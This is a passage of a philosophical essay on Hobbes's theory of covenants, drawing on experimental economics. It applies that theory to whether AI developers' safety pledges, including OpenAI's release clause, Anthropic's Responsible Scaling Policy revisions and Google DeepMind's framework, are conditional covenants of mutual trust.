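Private judgement matters most when the signs are ambiguous. If the timber household uses half its stack to mend its own roof in August, it may be short of timber by spring, or it may intend to cut more. Sensible people could disagree about which is likelier, but the household at risk decides. This makes it easier for suspicious people to claim release, and where everyone is watching everyone else, new signs will not be rare. Kings with forts and spies on their frontiers can nearly always point to a new fort. The requirement may therefore be easy to meet, but a party that claims release must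 still identify a new cause of fear.

### The cause of fear that nobody can remove

The strongest evidence against the new-cause reading is Hobbes's claim in chapter 15 that there can be no injustice until the cause of fear is removed, and that nobody can remove it in the natural condition. If the cause is always present in that condition, it cannot be new.

A defender of this reading can start from the words "where there is a fear". Hobbes is describing covenants that someone has come to doubt, and he refers the reader to "the former chapter", where he had said what kind of fear counts. On this interpretation, new causes of fear can always arise in the state of nature, so any covenant there may become void later even if it binds now. A sovereign removes that possibility by making the other party's bad intentions harmless.

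This reading explains why Hobbes thought such covenants insecure, but not why he said there could be no injustice. If the grain household sells its grain in July for no reason, it has broken a valid covenant, which is unjust by Hobbes's own definition. The reading also doesn't explain his remarks that covenants become valid only under a civil power and that unsecured mutual promises "are no covenants". These statements cannot all be accurate as they stand, because they conflict with the weaker prince's duty to keep his peace and with the validity of leagues.

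Readers who think covenants of mutual trust are always void in the state of nature must therefore explain away the passages on new causes, the weaker prince and the leagues, as well as the note in *De Cive*. Readers who think these covenants bind until a new cause of fear appears must treat a few sentences in chapter 15 as overstatements. The second reading seems better because every reader has to soften those sentences anyway to keep the prisoner's promise of ransom binding. Hobbes is also arguing there about where justice and property come from, whereas in chapter 14 he directly addresses which fears void a covenant.

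The best-known modern defence of the wider view behind this reading is Howard Warrender's *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1957). Warrender argued that people already have obligations in the state of nature, and that a sovereign provides the security that many of those obligations need to take effect. He also traced the obligations to God's commands. A new-cause reader need not accept this, because Hobbes's paragraph on new causes relies only on what a promiser may fairly offer as an excuse.

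### Experiments on covenants with and without a sword

Both readings depend partly on how weakly promises bind people without force. If hardly anyone keeps a promise unless forced to, even a small new sign should be enough to end a covenant, but if most people do, the lack of force is a poor reason for suspicion. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested promises alone, punishment alone, and the two together. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, describes the design and results of the wider series of experiments.

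Eight people played 20 to 30 rounds for money. In each round, every player divided 10 tokens, or 25 in another version, between a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token and a common pool. The pool resembled a fishing ground, where each extra boat reduces everyone's catch. Each token in the pool earned 23 − 0.25*X* cents, where *X* was the total number of tokens in it. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool, each earning 14 cents. But a player with four tokens in the pool could then add a fifth and gain 7.75 cents, while the other seven players lost 8 cents between them. If everyone reasoned this way, the total would rise to 64 tokens, and in the 10-token version each player would earn 66 cents a round instead of 91.

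An agreement to stay at 36 is a pact of restraint, and standard game theory predicts that it will make no difference if nobody enforces it. In the experiments on communication, the groups first played ten rounds without talking. Before each further round, they met face to face, agreed on a plan, and went back to their terminals to decide in private. Afterwards they saw the group's total but not who had contributed what.

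The table gives the average return as a share of the maximum available, and how often players broke their agreement where Ostrom reports it.

| Condition | Tokens each | Share of maximum | Defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without talk | 25 | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain | |
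| One talk, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | |
| Group chose its own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Group declined to choose fines | 25 | 56% | 42% |

In the 25-token version, letting players talk without any means of enforcing their agreements raised returns from slightly below zero to 62 per cent. In the 10-token version, players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 opportunities. When the total showed that someone had cheated, the others complained loudly about the unknown culprit, and the cheats tended to go back to the agreed level. Players defected more often when they had more tokens to tempt them, as one would expect from Hobbes's account of the passions.

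Fines did little by themselves. A player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else, and some players who had been fined retaliated against people they only suspected of fining them. The groups that agreed on both a plan and a scale of fines did best. But only six groups could choose whether to adopt fines, and the two that declined may have been less cooperative to begin with, so their 42 per cent defection rate does not show what fines would have achieved.

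The players' behaviour resembles the new-cause reading in that they did not treat the lack of enforcement as a reason to break their word, but did react when a new total showed that someone had broken his. Even then, Ostrom reports, they did not refuse all cooperation after a single breach (the "grim trigger" strategy). They were slower to give up on an agreement than Hobbes would have required.

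Later experiments support the finding about talk more clearly than the finding about punishment. Cason and Gangadharan (2016) report in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* that punishment by other players raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not the players could make informal agreements. The agreements were significantly more effective. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020), in *Covenants before the swords*, studied groups whose members gained unequally from cooperating. Talking let most of these groups reach an agreement, and the threat of punishment discouraged members from breaking it. Punishment has better support from a related 2006 experiment, in which groups that could reward cooperators and punish defectors outperformed groups that could not. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* describes an exact replication with 1,008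 participants, in which the result held in five of seven laboratories.

None of these players was in a state of nature. The stakes were small, nobody could injure anyone else, and the experimenters guaranteed the payments and collected the fines. A common power therefore enforced the rules of the game, though not the promises. Hobbes could accept every result and still say that men with weapons and something to lose would behave differently. But the results do count against the general claim that promises without force give no assurance, and an always-void reader needs that claim to hold for small bargains as well as for peace treaties.

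## Why a covenant performed by one side binds the other

In September the grain household delivers its grain to its neighbour. On both readings the neighbour now owes the timber, even though nobody can force him to deliver it, so it matters much less whether the June agreement bound anyone over the summer. Hobbes defends the view that such a debt is binding with a hard case, a promise someone makes to save his own life.

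### The prisoner and the robber

Hobbes says that a prisoner of war who promises his captor a ransom must pay it even after the captor has let him go and can no longer reach him. They have made a contract in which one gets his life and the other is to get money, and no law in the state of nature forbids the payment. Hobbes adds that a man may lawfully covenant out of fear to do anything he may lawfully do without being obliged to. The prisoner was always free to give his captor money, so he can bind himself to give it.

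Fear voids one covenant and not the other because the two fears are different. A household that is due to deliver first fears that the other side will not deliver what it promised in return. The prisoner made his bargain because he feared death, and the captor removed that danger by releasing him.

In *De Cive*, Hobbes imagines a man who saves his life by promising to pay a robber £100 the next day and not to have him arrested. Hobbes gives two reasons why fear does not void such a promise, though something else might. First, people form governments out of fear of mutual slaughter, so if fear voided promises, it would void the promises on which governments rest. Second, a captor would be a fool to trust a prisoner who was not bound by his promise. Prisoners would suffer most from a rule that released them from such promises, since captors would have less reason to spare them.

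In the state of nature everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies, so a captor who spares a prisoner's life gives up part of that right. This answers the objection that he gave the prisoner only what he had no right to withhold. The answer does not work for a robber in a country with laws, who never had a right to kill his victim. Hobbes still says that the victim owes the money until the civil law discharges him. He can say this in *De Cive* because he bases the debt on a benefit received, and the victim has received one whether or not the robber had any right to threaten him. In the Latin *Leviathan*, as Eggers points out, Hobbes no longer mentions the benefit in this argument and says that one party transfers a right over life and the other a right over money. That version fits the prisoner of war better than the robber's victim.

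### What accepting the grain shows

The first delivery also settles what the second household's promise meant. Hobbes argues in *De Cive* that by delivering its grain, the first household shows its neighbour that it took his words about the spring as a firm commitment. If he had meant something looser, he could have stopped the carts. By letting them unload, he clearly signals that he means to perform, and his words about the future then transfer the right as fully as words in the present tense would.

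This argument works only if he had a chance to object. If the grain arrived while he was away at market, his silence would show nothing until he came home, and he could still send it back. But if he keeps the grain, he cannot excuse himself by saying that he had privately decided in July not to deliver. Hobbes's argument depends on the signs a man gives, and a man who accepts the grain while planning to cheat gives the same signs as an honest one.

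The reason for excusing the first performer no longer applies either. In September the grain household had to judge whether its neighbour was likely enough to deliver to justify the risk. The neighbour faces no such risk in the spring, because the grain household has already done its part.

The neighbour who owes the wood might still say that delivering it would endanger his life, perhaps because he needs it to survive a late frost. Corsa (2011), in *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, argues that a second performer can never honestly plead this about a valid covenant. Nobody can give up the right to save himself from death, so no valid covenant can require a performance that would kill the performer. But this is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether a delivery that looked safe in June might be deadly by spring. The neighbour may keep his last logs if he would freeze without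 them, but not just to be more comfortable.

### The question Hobbes puts to the Foole

In his reply to the Foole in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes sets aside mutual promises without security. He considers only cases where one side has already performed or some authority can compel performance. In both cases, he holds that the other party does not act against reason, or against its own interest, by keeping its word. He argues that a man who breaks faith with the confederates he needs for survival can stay among them only through their mistake, which he cannot count on. Even if he prospers by luck, his choice was still unwise.

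Corsa reads the "or" in this passage literally, so prior performance is enough to bind the second party, even without a sovereign. He reports an objection from the political theorist Pasquale Pasquino, who notes that the Latin *Leviathan* has *et* ("and") here instead. On Pasquino's reading, Hobbes corrected himself in 1668, and the question arises only where one party has performed and a power exists to compel the other. The passage would then contain no argument that the second performer should keep his word in the state of nature.

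Corsa replies that the Latin text still places the argument about confederates in the natural condition, where everyone is everyone's enemy. That argument would have little purpose if nobody there had a covenant to keep. The ransom is better evidence against Pasquino, because Hobbes kept the exchange of life for money in the Latin edition, and a prisoner of war and his captor usually have no common sovereign.

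### What limits the debt

The civil law can cancel the debt by forbidding the payment. Hobbes says the thing promised then becomes unlawful, so the promise no longer binds him who made it. A sovereign could therefore release the robber's victim from his promise to pay and his promise not to report the crime.

An earlier covenant can also void the neighbour's debt. If he had already promised the same timber to a miller in May, only that first promise binds him. Delivering the grain does not change this, because it cannot give him back a right he has already transferred. Hobbes does not say what should happen to the grain. It would be strange if the neighbour could keep it for nothing, and Hobbes's reasoning about impossible performances suggests that the neighbour should at least pay what the timber was worth.

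If a winter fire destroys the timber, *Leviathan* requires the neighbour to give its value instead, or to make an honest effort if he cannot. In *De Cive*, Hobbes mentions only the effort, because "the things themselves are not in our power". He adds there that bad luck does not free the promiser completely, because the other party has already given him a benefit in return for something of value, on condition that he could provide it. The neighbour still received the grain, even though the fire affects what he can give in return.

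Hobbes says that a promise of something known to be impossible is no covenant. Read strictly, this rule would help a swindler who took the grain knowing that he had no timber and could not get any. The rule makes more sense if it applies only when both parties know the promise cannot be kept, because then neither has relied on it.

A debt normally ends only when the debtor performs or the creditor forgives him. The debtor keeps his right to resist violence. If a captor comes with armed men to collect his ransom, the prisoner may fight them, but he still owes the money.

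### Whether a new fear can release the second performer

Hobbes's rule about new causes of fear applies to covenants that neither side has yet performed, so it can release the weaker prince from his peace agreement but not the freed prisoner from his promise to pay a ransom. The captor has already let the prisoner go, so the prisoner can't suspect that he will fail to perform.

Suppose, though, that the freed prisoner hears that his captor is arming to attack the prisoner's village and will spend the ransom on muskets. If the captor had also promised to leave the village alone, he has not finished performing, and his preparations are a new cause of fear that he will break that promise. If he promised only to release the prisoner, he has done everything he agreed to do, and the prisoner can appeal only to his right to defend his life.

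That appeal seems to postpone the debt rather than cancel it. Corsa argues that the laws of nature, which always bind in conscience, also require a person to act on them unless he honestly believes that doing so would endanger his life. He cites a note in *De Cive* in which Hobbes says that a man can break the laws of nature by claiming that something is necessary for his preservation without believing it. On this account, the prisoner may withhold the ransom while the danger lasts, as long as he sincerely intends to pay afterward. A general worry that money makes an enemy stronger is not enough, because he knew that when he made the promise, and Hobbes does not accept a known danger as a new excuse.

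### Performance in stages

Hobbes writes as if each party performs all at once, but many exchanges happen in stages. Suppose the grain household agrees to send three loads, and its neighbour agrees to send a bundle of timber after each one. Once the first load arrives, the neighbour is the second performer in that exchange, while the other two exchanges are still a covenant of mutual trust. If the grain household learns that he has been selling his timber, it may have good reason to stop sending grain. He still owes the first bundle, whatever happens to the rest of the agreement.

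This works only if each part is useful by itself. If the first household had agreed to dig a well in return for the timber and stopped halfway, the neighbour would have a dry hole. For Hobbes, the second performer's obligation depends on receiving the benefit "for which he promiseth", and half a well may not provide any of that benefit.

Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, notes that when two parties exchange promises to perform at different times, the exchange can become a case where one party has already performed. Hobbes's reply to the Foole therefore covers more agreements than his division of cases suggests. He sets aside mutual promises made without security on either side, but if two parties exchange such promises in June and one has performed by September, the other can then be obliged to perform without any new promise.

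Promises of restraint are different. Suppose two neighbours agree not to attack each other at night. By morning each has held back and been safe in return, so neither owes the other anything for that night. The next night again depends on trust. A hundred quiet nights may be good evidence of what a neighbour will do, but they do not make either neighbour a second performer. But if one gave up his weapons a week before the other was due to do the same, the other would then owe it to him to give up his own.

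### Where the duty comes from

It is less clear why the neighbour must deliver the timber when nobody can make him. The philosophers D. D. Raphael and Brian Barry, whose reading Eggers describes and rejects, held that a covenant creates a moral obligation of its own. On their account, the laws of nature are advice for people who want to stay alive, but a covenant binds unconditionally, whether or not performing it benefits the promiser, because he voluntarily gave up a right.

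Several passages support them. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes uses the word "injury" for breaking a covenant but not for breaking a law of nature. He adds that whoever breaks a covenant contradicts himself, because he wills to do and not to do the same thing at the same time. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he writes that every obligation a person has arises from "some Act of his own".

Eggers answers that the promiser's will in June does not contradict his will the following spring, because they belong to different times. Hobbes seems to have noticed this, since in *Leviathan* he treats making a covenant and breaking it as separate acts. Eggers also argues that the loss of a right cannot explain the obligation. As Barry himself recognised, Hobbes uses being obliged by a contract to mean having given up a right. Hobbes also thinks people always act for some good to themselves, so an obligation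 that served no interest of theirs could never move them.

Eggers himself thinks the duty is prudential, meaning that it rests on the promiser's interest in his own survival. Some of his best evidence comes from the Latin *Leviathan*. Hobbes had written in English that a lawful covenant binds "in the sight of God" without an oath, but in Latin he wrote that it binds by force of the law of nature. Since Hobbes defines the laws of nature as rules for self-preservation, this seems to settle what his official explanation was.

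The prudential explanation is weak when nobody will discover the breach. Suppose the freed prisoner is home, his captor is far away, and no one else knows about the ransom. He could keep the money without consequence. Kiesselbach argues that Hobbes saw this difficulty and had no answer to it, because his reply to the Foole works only against people whom others can identify as covenant-breakers. Hobbes never discusses what someone should do if he can break a covenant safely.

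Kiesselbach finds signs of Hobbes's doubts in the text. The English *Leviathan* says that a man who breaks his covenant "declareth" that he thinks it reasonable to do so, and Hobbes cut these words from the Latin version. Kiesselbach thinks he did so because they drew attention to the weakest part of his argument. Hobbes also says that an unjust man's will follows the apparent benefit of what he does, whereas a just man's follows justice. This contrast is hard to explain if people's only reason to be just is their own benefit.

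The cut alone is weak evidence, since authors drop words for many reasons. Kiesselbach reports that Hoekstra sees it as a small change to an argument that was only ever against breaking covenants openly or nearly so. The passage about the just man is stronger evidence, because there Hobbes separates justice from benefit.

Corsa tries to close the gap by considering character instead of single acts. A man might get away with one breach, but if he is disposed to break covenants whenever it pays, his companions will probably notice in the end and treat him badly. Corsa concedes that this may not persuade someone who owes a ransom to a thief from an isolated foreign country. He therefore adds a second argument, drawn from Hobbes's remarks on magnanimity, that only a just person can be as happy as possible.

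Eggers is more convincing about what Hobbes meant, but on that reading Hobbes's rule covers more people than his reason for it does. Hobbes says without qualification that prisoners trusted with their ransom must pay it, yet his argument from confederates gives a clear reason to pay only to those who might be found out if they didn't. Raphael and Barry's account covers every prisoner, but only by assuming that giving up a right binds a person even when he would gain by taking it back.

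### Why the duty gives the first performer no assurance

The neighbour owes the timber only after the household has taken the risk of delivering its grain. In September, the household may know that delivering the grain would oblige him to supply the timber in the spring, but not whether he will do so. If he defaults, the household can justly complain and warn others, but it will not have the timber. Hobbes can therefore consistently say that the household may refuse to deliver first and that the neighbour would be bound if the household did deliver.

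Combining this with the reply to the Foole still raises a difficulty. If defaulting is against reason, the grain household should expect a reasonable neighbour to deliver. Its suspicion would then be unreasonable, and covenants of mutual trust would bind without any common power. Hobbes avoids this result because he does not expect most people to be reasonable. The ambition, greed and anger that lead people to break promises can also lead them to ignore good advice, so the household may expect a default even if it thinks defaulting would be foolish.

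Economists have studied how people behave in this position with a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player chooses whether to cooperate and the second sees that choice before making his own. The second player earns more by defecting whatever the first has done, so in a single game, a second player who cared only about his own earnings would never return cooperation. Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran such an experiment in Britain and the United States, varying the incentives and having players repeat the game. The first player's choice influenced cooperation more than any other factor they examined. They take this as evidence that people were returning cooperation, since an unconditional altruist would cooperate whatever the first player did.

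Clark and Sefton also found that players cooperated less as they repeated the game, and that second movers reciprocated less when it cost them more. Hobbes would have expected the second result, since he held that promises give way to strong desires. That result suggests that a first performer should worry most when the other side will have to give up a lot in return. But these second movers had promised nothing, so when they returned cooperation, they were closer to showing what Hobbes calls gratitude than to keeping a covenant. A promise might have made them more reliable, as talking did in the experiments that Ostrom describes.

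Taking turns can itself encourage cooperation. In *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens (2022) compared players who moved in turn with players who moved at the same time, in games repeated indefinitely. In theory, the order of moves does not affect whether cooperation can last. But in an earlier working paper on the experiment, they report that moving in turn raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. When those incentives were very low, players rarely cooperated. Ghidoni and Suetens point out that a second mover does not have to guess what the first will do. Hobbes's second performer cannot plead suspicion for the same reason.

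First movers have to guess how the other player will respond. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, asked players in a sequential prisoner's dilemma what they expected of one another, and on average their expectations were accurate. Given those expectations, about 80 per cent of first movers made the best choice for themselves, either in money or under a theory in which people also value returning kindness. The other 20 per cent were almost always kinder than that theory predicts.

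## The case that safety pledges are covenants of mutual trust

A safety pledge is an AI developer's public promise to test, safeguard, delay or pause a system under stated conditions. Most are promises of restraint, the kind that puts Hobbes's first performer in the most danger. If one company holds back a system it cannot make safe and its rival releases a similar one, the first company may lose customers and investors, and the public faces the danger anyway. Some developers have concluded that their pledges should hold only while rivals accept similar limits. On that view, each developer is like the grain household in September, which has only its neighbour's word to rely on.

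Several companies have written the condition into their policies as a release clause that lets them relax their pledges if rivals do not act likewise. The clauses differ over what a developer must know about its rivals, in much the same way as the two readings of Hobbes differ.

### OpenAI's release clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards the company requires for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer of the most capable models released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

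OpenAI promised that before making such an adjustment, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which in context means more protective than the rival's.

This clause follows the new-cause reading, since a rival's action can relax OpenAI's requirements but a general worry about competition cannot. In some ways OpenAI is stricter with itself than Hobbes would be. He accepts any new sign that the other party does not intend to perform, while OpenAI waits until a rival actually releases a system. He also says that this suspicion voids the covenant, but OpenAI would still owe a reduced level of protection.

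OpenAI still judges for itself whether the clause applies. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject the safety advisers' recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Hobbes's doubting party also judges for himself, but he need not tell anyone how he reached his conclusion. OpenAI has promised to announce an adjustment, which at least gives outsiders something to dispute.

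The condition about overall risk could limit the clause a good deal, depending on the kind of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's poorly protected system creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the danger is that terrorists will misuse whichever system is easier to misuse, a slightly better protected one from OpenAI adds little risk. But if each system might escape its developer's control, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. The rival's recklessness would then be a poor excuse for OpenAI's, because OpenAI would have nearly doubled the risk. So a developer can't assume that its own contribution is small just because someone else has already created a risk.

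Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" in the first place. But OpenAI later wrote, in a separate document on its legal duties, that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

### How Anthropic's commitment to pause became conditional

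Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a promise that depended much less on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. "Scaling" meant making its systems more capable.

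In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described these as protocols "we are unilaterally adopting", although it hoped that every frontier developer would adopt something similar. Under a footnote to the policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other companies' models, because a rival creating a catastrophic risk would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same. The policy did allow Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

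Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote from that version in which Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But in version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic still committed to restricting deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had the safeguards a model required.

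Anthropic gave up the general commitment in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it separated what it planned to do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributed the change to a collective action problem. The risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

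Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards at all; Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

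Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason for the change that has nothing to do with rivals breaking their word. Under the old policy, he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. The company therefore felt great pressure to find that its models were below those thresholds. He doesn't think it made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. His account suggests that an unconditional promise can backfire when the promiser also decides whether it has come due.

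Version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" refers here to models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it undertakes | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
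| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The second commitment reverses OpenAI's default. OpenAI's requirements apply until it confirms that a rival has behaved badly, but Anthropic's duty to match its competitors begins only when it has strong evidence that all of them are behaving well. If neither company can tell what its rivals are doing, OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place, while this commitment does not require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic has in effect adopted the always-void reading, on which a party owes nothing until it has assurance.

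Assurance about every competitor is also much harder to get than assurance about one. If Anthropic had five competitors whose conduct was independent, and was 90 per cent confident in each, it could be only about 59 per cent confident in all five (0.9⁵). Hobbes's examples usually involve two parties, so they don't show this difficulty. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

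The first commitment resembles Hobbes's rule that the laws of nature require outward action only where it is safe. A developer with a clear lead has no excuse for going ahead, because it can delay without becoming vulnerable to competitors, but its duty to delay ends once a competitor catches up.

Anthropic has retained these commitments in later revisions, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It also writes there that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which it first spelled out in version 3.1, in April. Anthropic explained in its record of changes at the time that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic 2026), but in Hobbes's terms a liberty to pause is the opposite of an obligation to pause.

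### Whether the first version bound Anthropic

If the 2023 policy had been a covenant, a collective action problem would not have released Anthropic from it under the new-cause reading. Anthropic already knew that rivals might race ahead, since the policy itself warned of a "race to the bottom". Karnofsky says that neither high risk from present systems nor a recent discovery about the prospects for regulation prompted the revision, which he presents mainly as a correction of design flaws. For Hobbes, a party that later realizes it made a bad bargain is still bound by it.

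But Anthropic had said from the start that it would update the policy, and it could do so without asking anyone outside the company. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws because he can repeal them. Whoever can bind can also release, he says, so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". A developer that can rewrite its pledge seems to be in the same position, unless someone else has acquired a right to have the pledge kept.

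People had disagreed about how firm the original promise was. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Before the change, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the policy did not strictly require pausing and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. Karnofsky points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had never said in their conversations that the policy depended on every other company adopting one.

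A condition that the promiser mentions only in a footnote, or not at all in conversation, does little to warn the people who hear the promise. Hobbes judges promises by the signs people give, so the impression Anthropic created matters as well as the wording of its pledge. But the people who formed that impression were mostly employees, researchers and the public. A rival developer had less reason to think Anthropic had promised it anything.

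### Google DeepMind and offers to stop if others do

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the broadest wording of the three. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it said that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless developers adopt them widely, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition does not require a rival to release anything dangerous. It also doesn't specify how many developers must adopt such protocols, or how similar the protocols must be. A developer looking for an excuse could find one more easily here than in OpenAI's clause.

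A promise to stop if everyone else stops may never require anything, though it looks more generous. If two developers each promise to stop if the other does, both keep their word even if neither ever stops. To turn these offers into a covenant, each developer would have to accept the other's, and they would have to agree on when to stop and what counts as stopping. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in September 2026 with "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, but agreeing that the industry should slow down does not settle any of these matters.

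Karnofsky comes close to making a conditional offer when he writes that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, but he doubts that one is. He does not think the race to build powerful AI is a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

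A prisoner's dilemma already includes the temptation to exploit someone else's restraint, so that temptation doesn't by itself justify rejecting the model. Karnofsky's objection makes more sense if some rivals prefer a race to a joint pause. In the games described earlier, each party gained 1 if both performed and nothing if neither did. If a joint pause is worth −1 to a company that hopes to catch up, it has no reason to agree to one, even if it trusts everybody. Hobbes assumes that people give up rights only for some good to themselves, so these companies would have no bargain to make. This explains why Anthropic might refuse to pause alone, but it weakens the claim that pledges are covenants of mutual trust, because rivals that would not benefit from one another's restraint have nothing to exchange.

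It also fits poorly with the official reason for version 3.0. A collective action problem is normally one in which everyone would gain if everyone cooperated. Anthropic as a company seems to think developers are in that position, but the man who led the rewrite thinks some of them are not.

### Who promised what to whom

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote and published their own policies, and none of them signed another's, so they appear to have exchanged no rights. For Hobbes, breaking a promise injures only the person to whom it was made, although the damage can fall on someone else. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant keeps it, the stranger suffers the damage, but the servant has injured the master, whom he had covenanted to obey. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards and a disaster followed, the public would suffer the damage, but it is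 hard to see what promise OpenAI would have broken to Anthropic.

One could argue that the developers have made a tacit covenant. Hobbes allows people to contract through signs other than express words, including actions and silence. Anthropic says that it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would copy one another's safeguards. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Each company could be said to have accepted limits in return for the others doing the same.

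But companies copy one another for many reasons, including pressure from staff and the hope of influencing regulation. OpenAI's release clause is also evidence against a tacit exchange. In a covenant, a sign that one party will not keep its promise releases the other, but OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, even one that has never published a safety policy. Such a developer could trigger the clause, and so release OpenAI from some of its requirements, without breaking a promise to anyone.

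The joint undertakings look more like agreements. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a system if its safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies made the same promises at the same time, before governments and the public, but did not make them conditional on one another's performance. It is unclear what, if anything, each received from the others in return.

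The promise to publish frameworks fared better than the promise to hold systems back. Several signatories published one, and Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require something similar. But since February 2026 Anthropic has also said that it cannot commit alone to keeping risks as low as its industry-wide recommendations would, which is hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise not to deploy. It might answer that each signatory sets its own thresholds. That would avoid an open breach, but only by letting each company decide how much it had promised.

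President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). A company can set up all of these whatever its competitors do, so it doesn't need to wait for assurance about them. The accord therefore looks more like six parallel promises to the government than a covenant among competitors. If the government gave nothing in return, Hobbes would probably class them as bare promises.

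Hobbes's second law of nature fits the release clauses better than his account of covenants does. The law requires people to give up liberty only when others are willing to do the same, and this condition applies before anyone has agreed to anything. A developer can therefore appeal to it by saying that its rivals have kept their liberty, without claiming that they have broken a promise. But the developer then has to admit that it has not yet given up its own liberty either.

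### Whether losing a lead is a danger of Hobbes's kind

Hobbes excuses the first performer because performing would endanger his "life and means of living". Losing a commercial lead does not obviously endanger either. A company that falls from first place to third still has property and customers, and its staff are safe. Even if it fails completely, its engineers can find other work, whereas a household that has given away its grain may starve.

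The argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. Building the most capable models takes a great deal of money, and a company that stopped for years might be unable to raise it. Karnofsky thinks that, on the schedule Anthropic expected, protecting models from theft by the most capable states would have required a pause of that length or something with a similar effect. On the threshold formula used earlier, with a gain of 1 from joint restraint, a short delay for testing that would lose the developer 0.25 if rivals did not follow is worth the risk if the developer is more than 20 per cent confident that they will. A long pause with a potential loss of 9 requires more than 90 per cent confidence.

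So a developer has a reasonable case for making a long pause conditional on what others do, but a poor case for doing the same with testing, reporting or modest delays. Anthropic divides its commitments in roughly this way. It promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks and to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do, and makes only the measures that could stop its work conditional.

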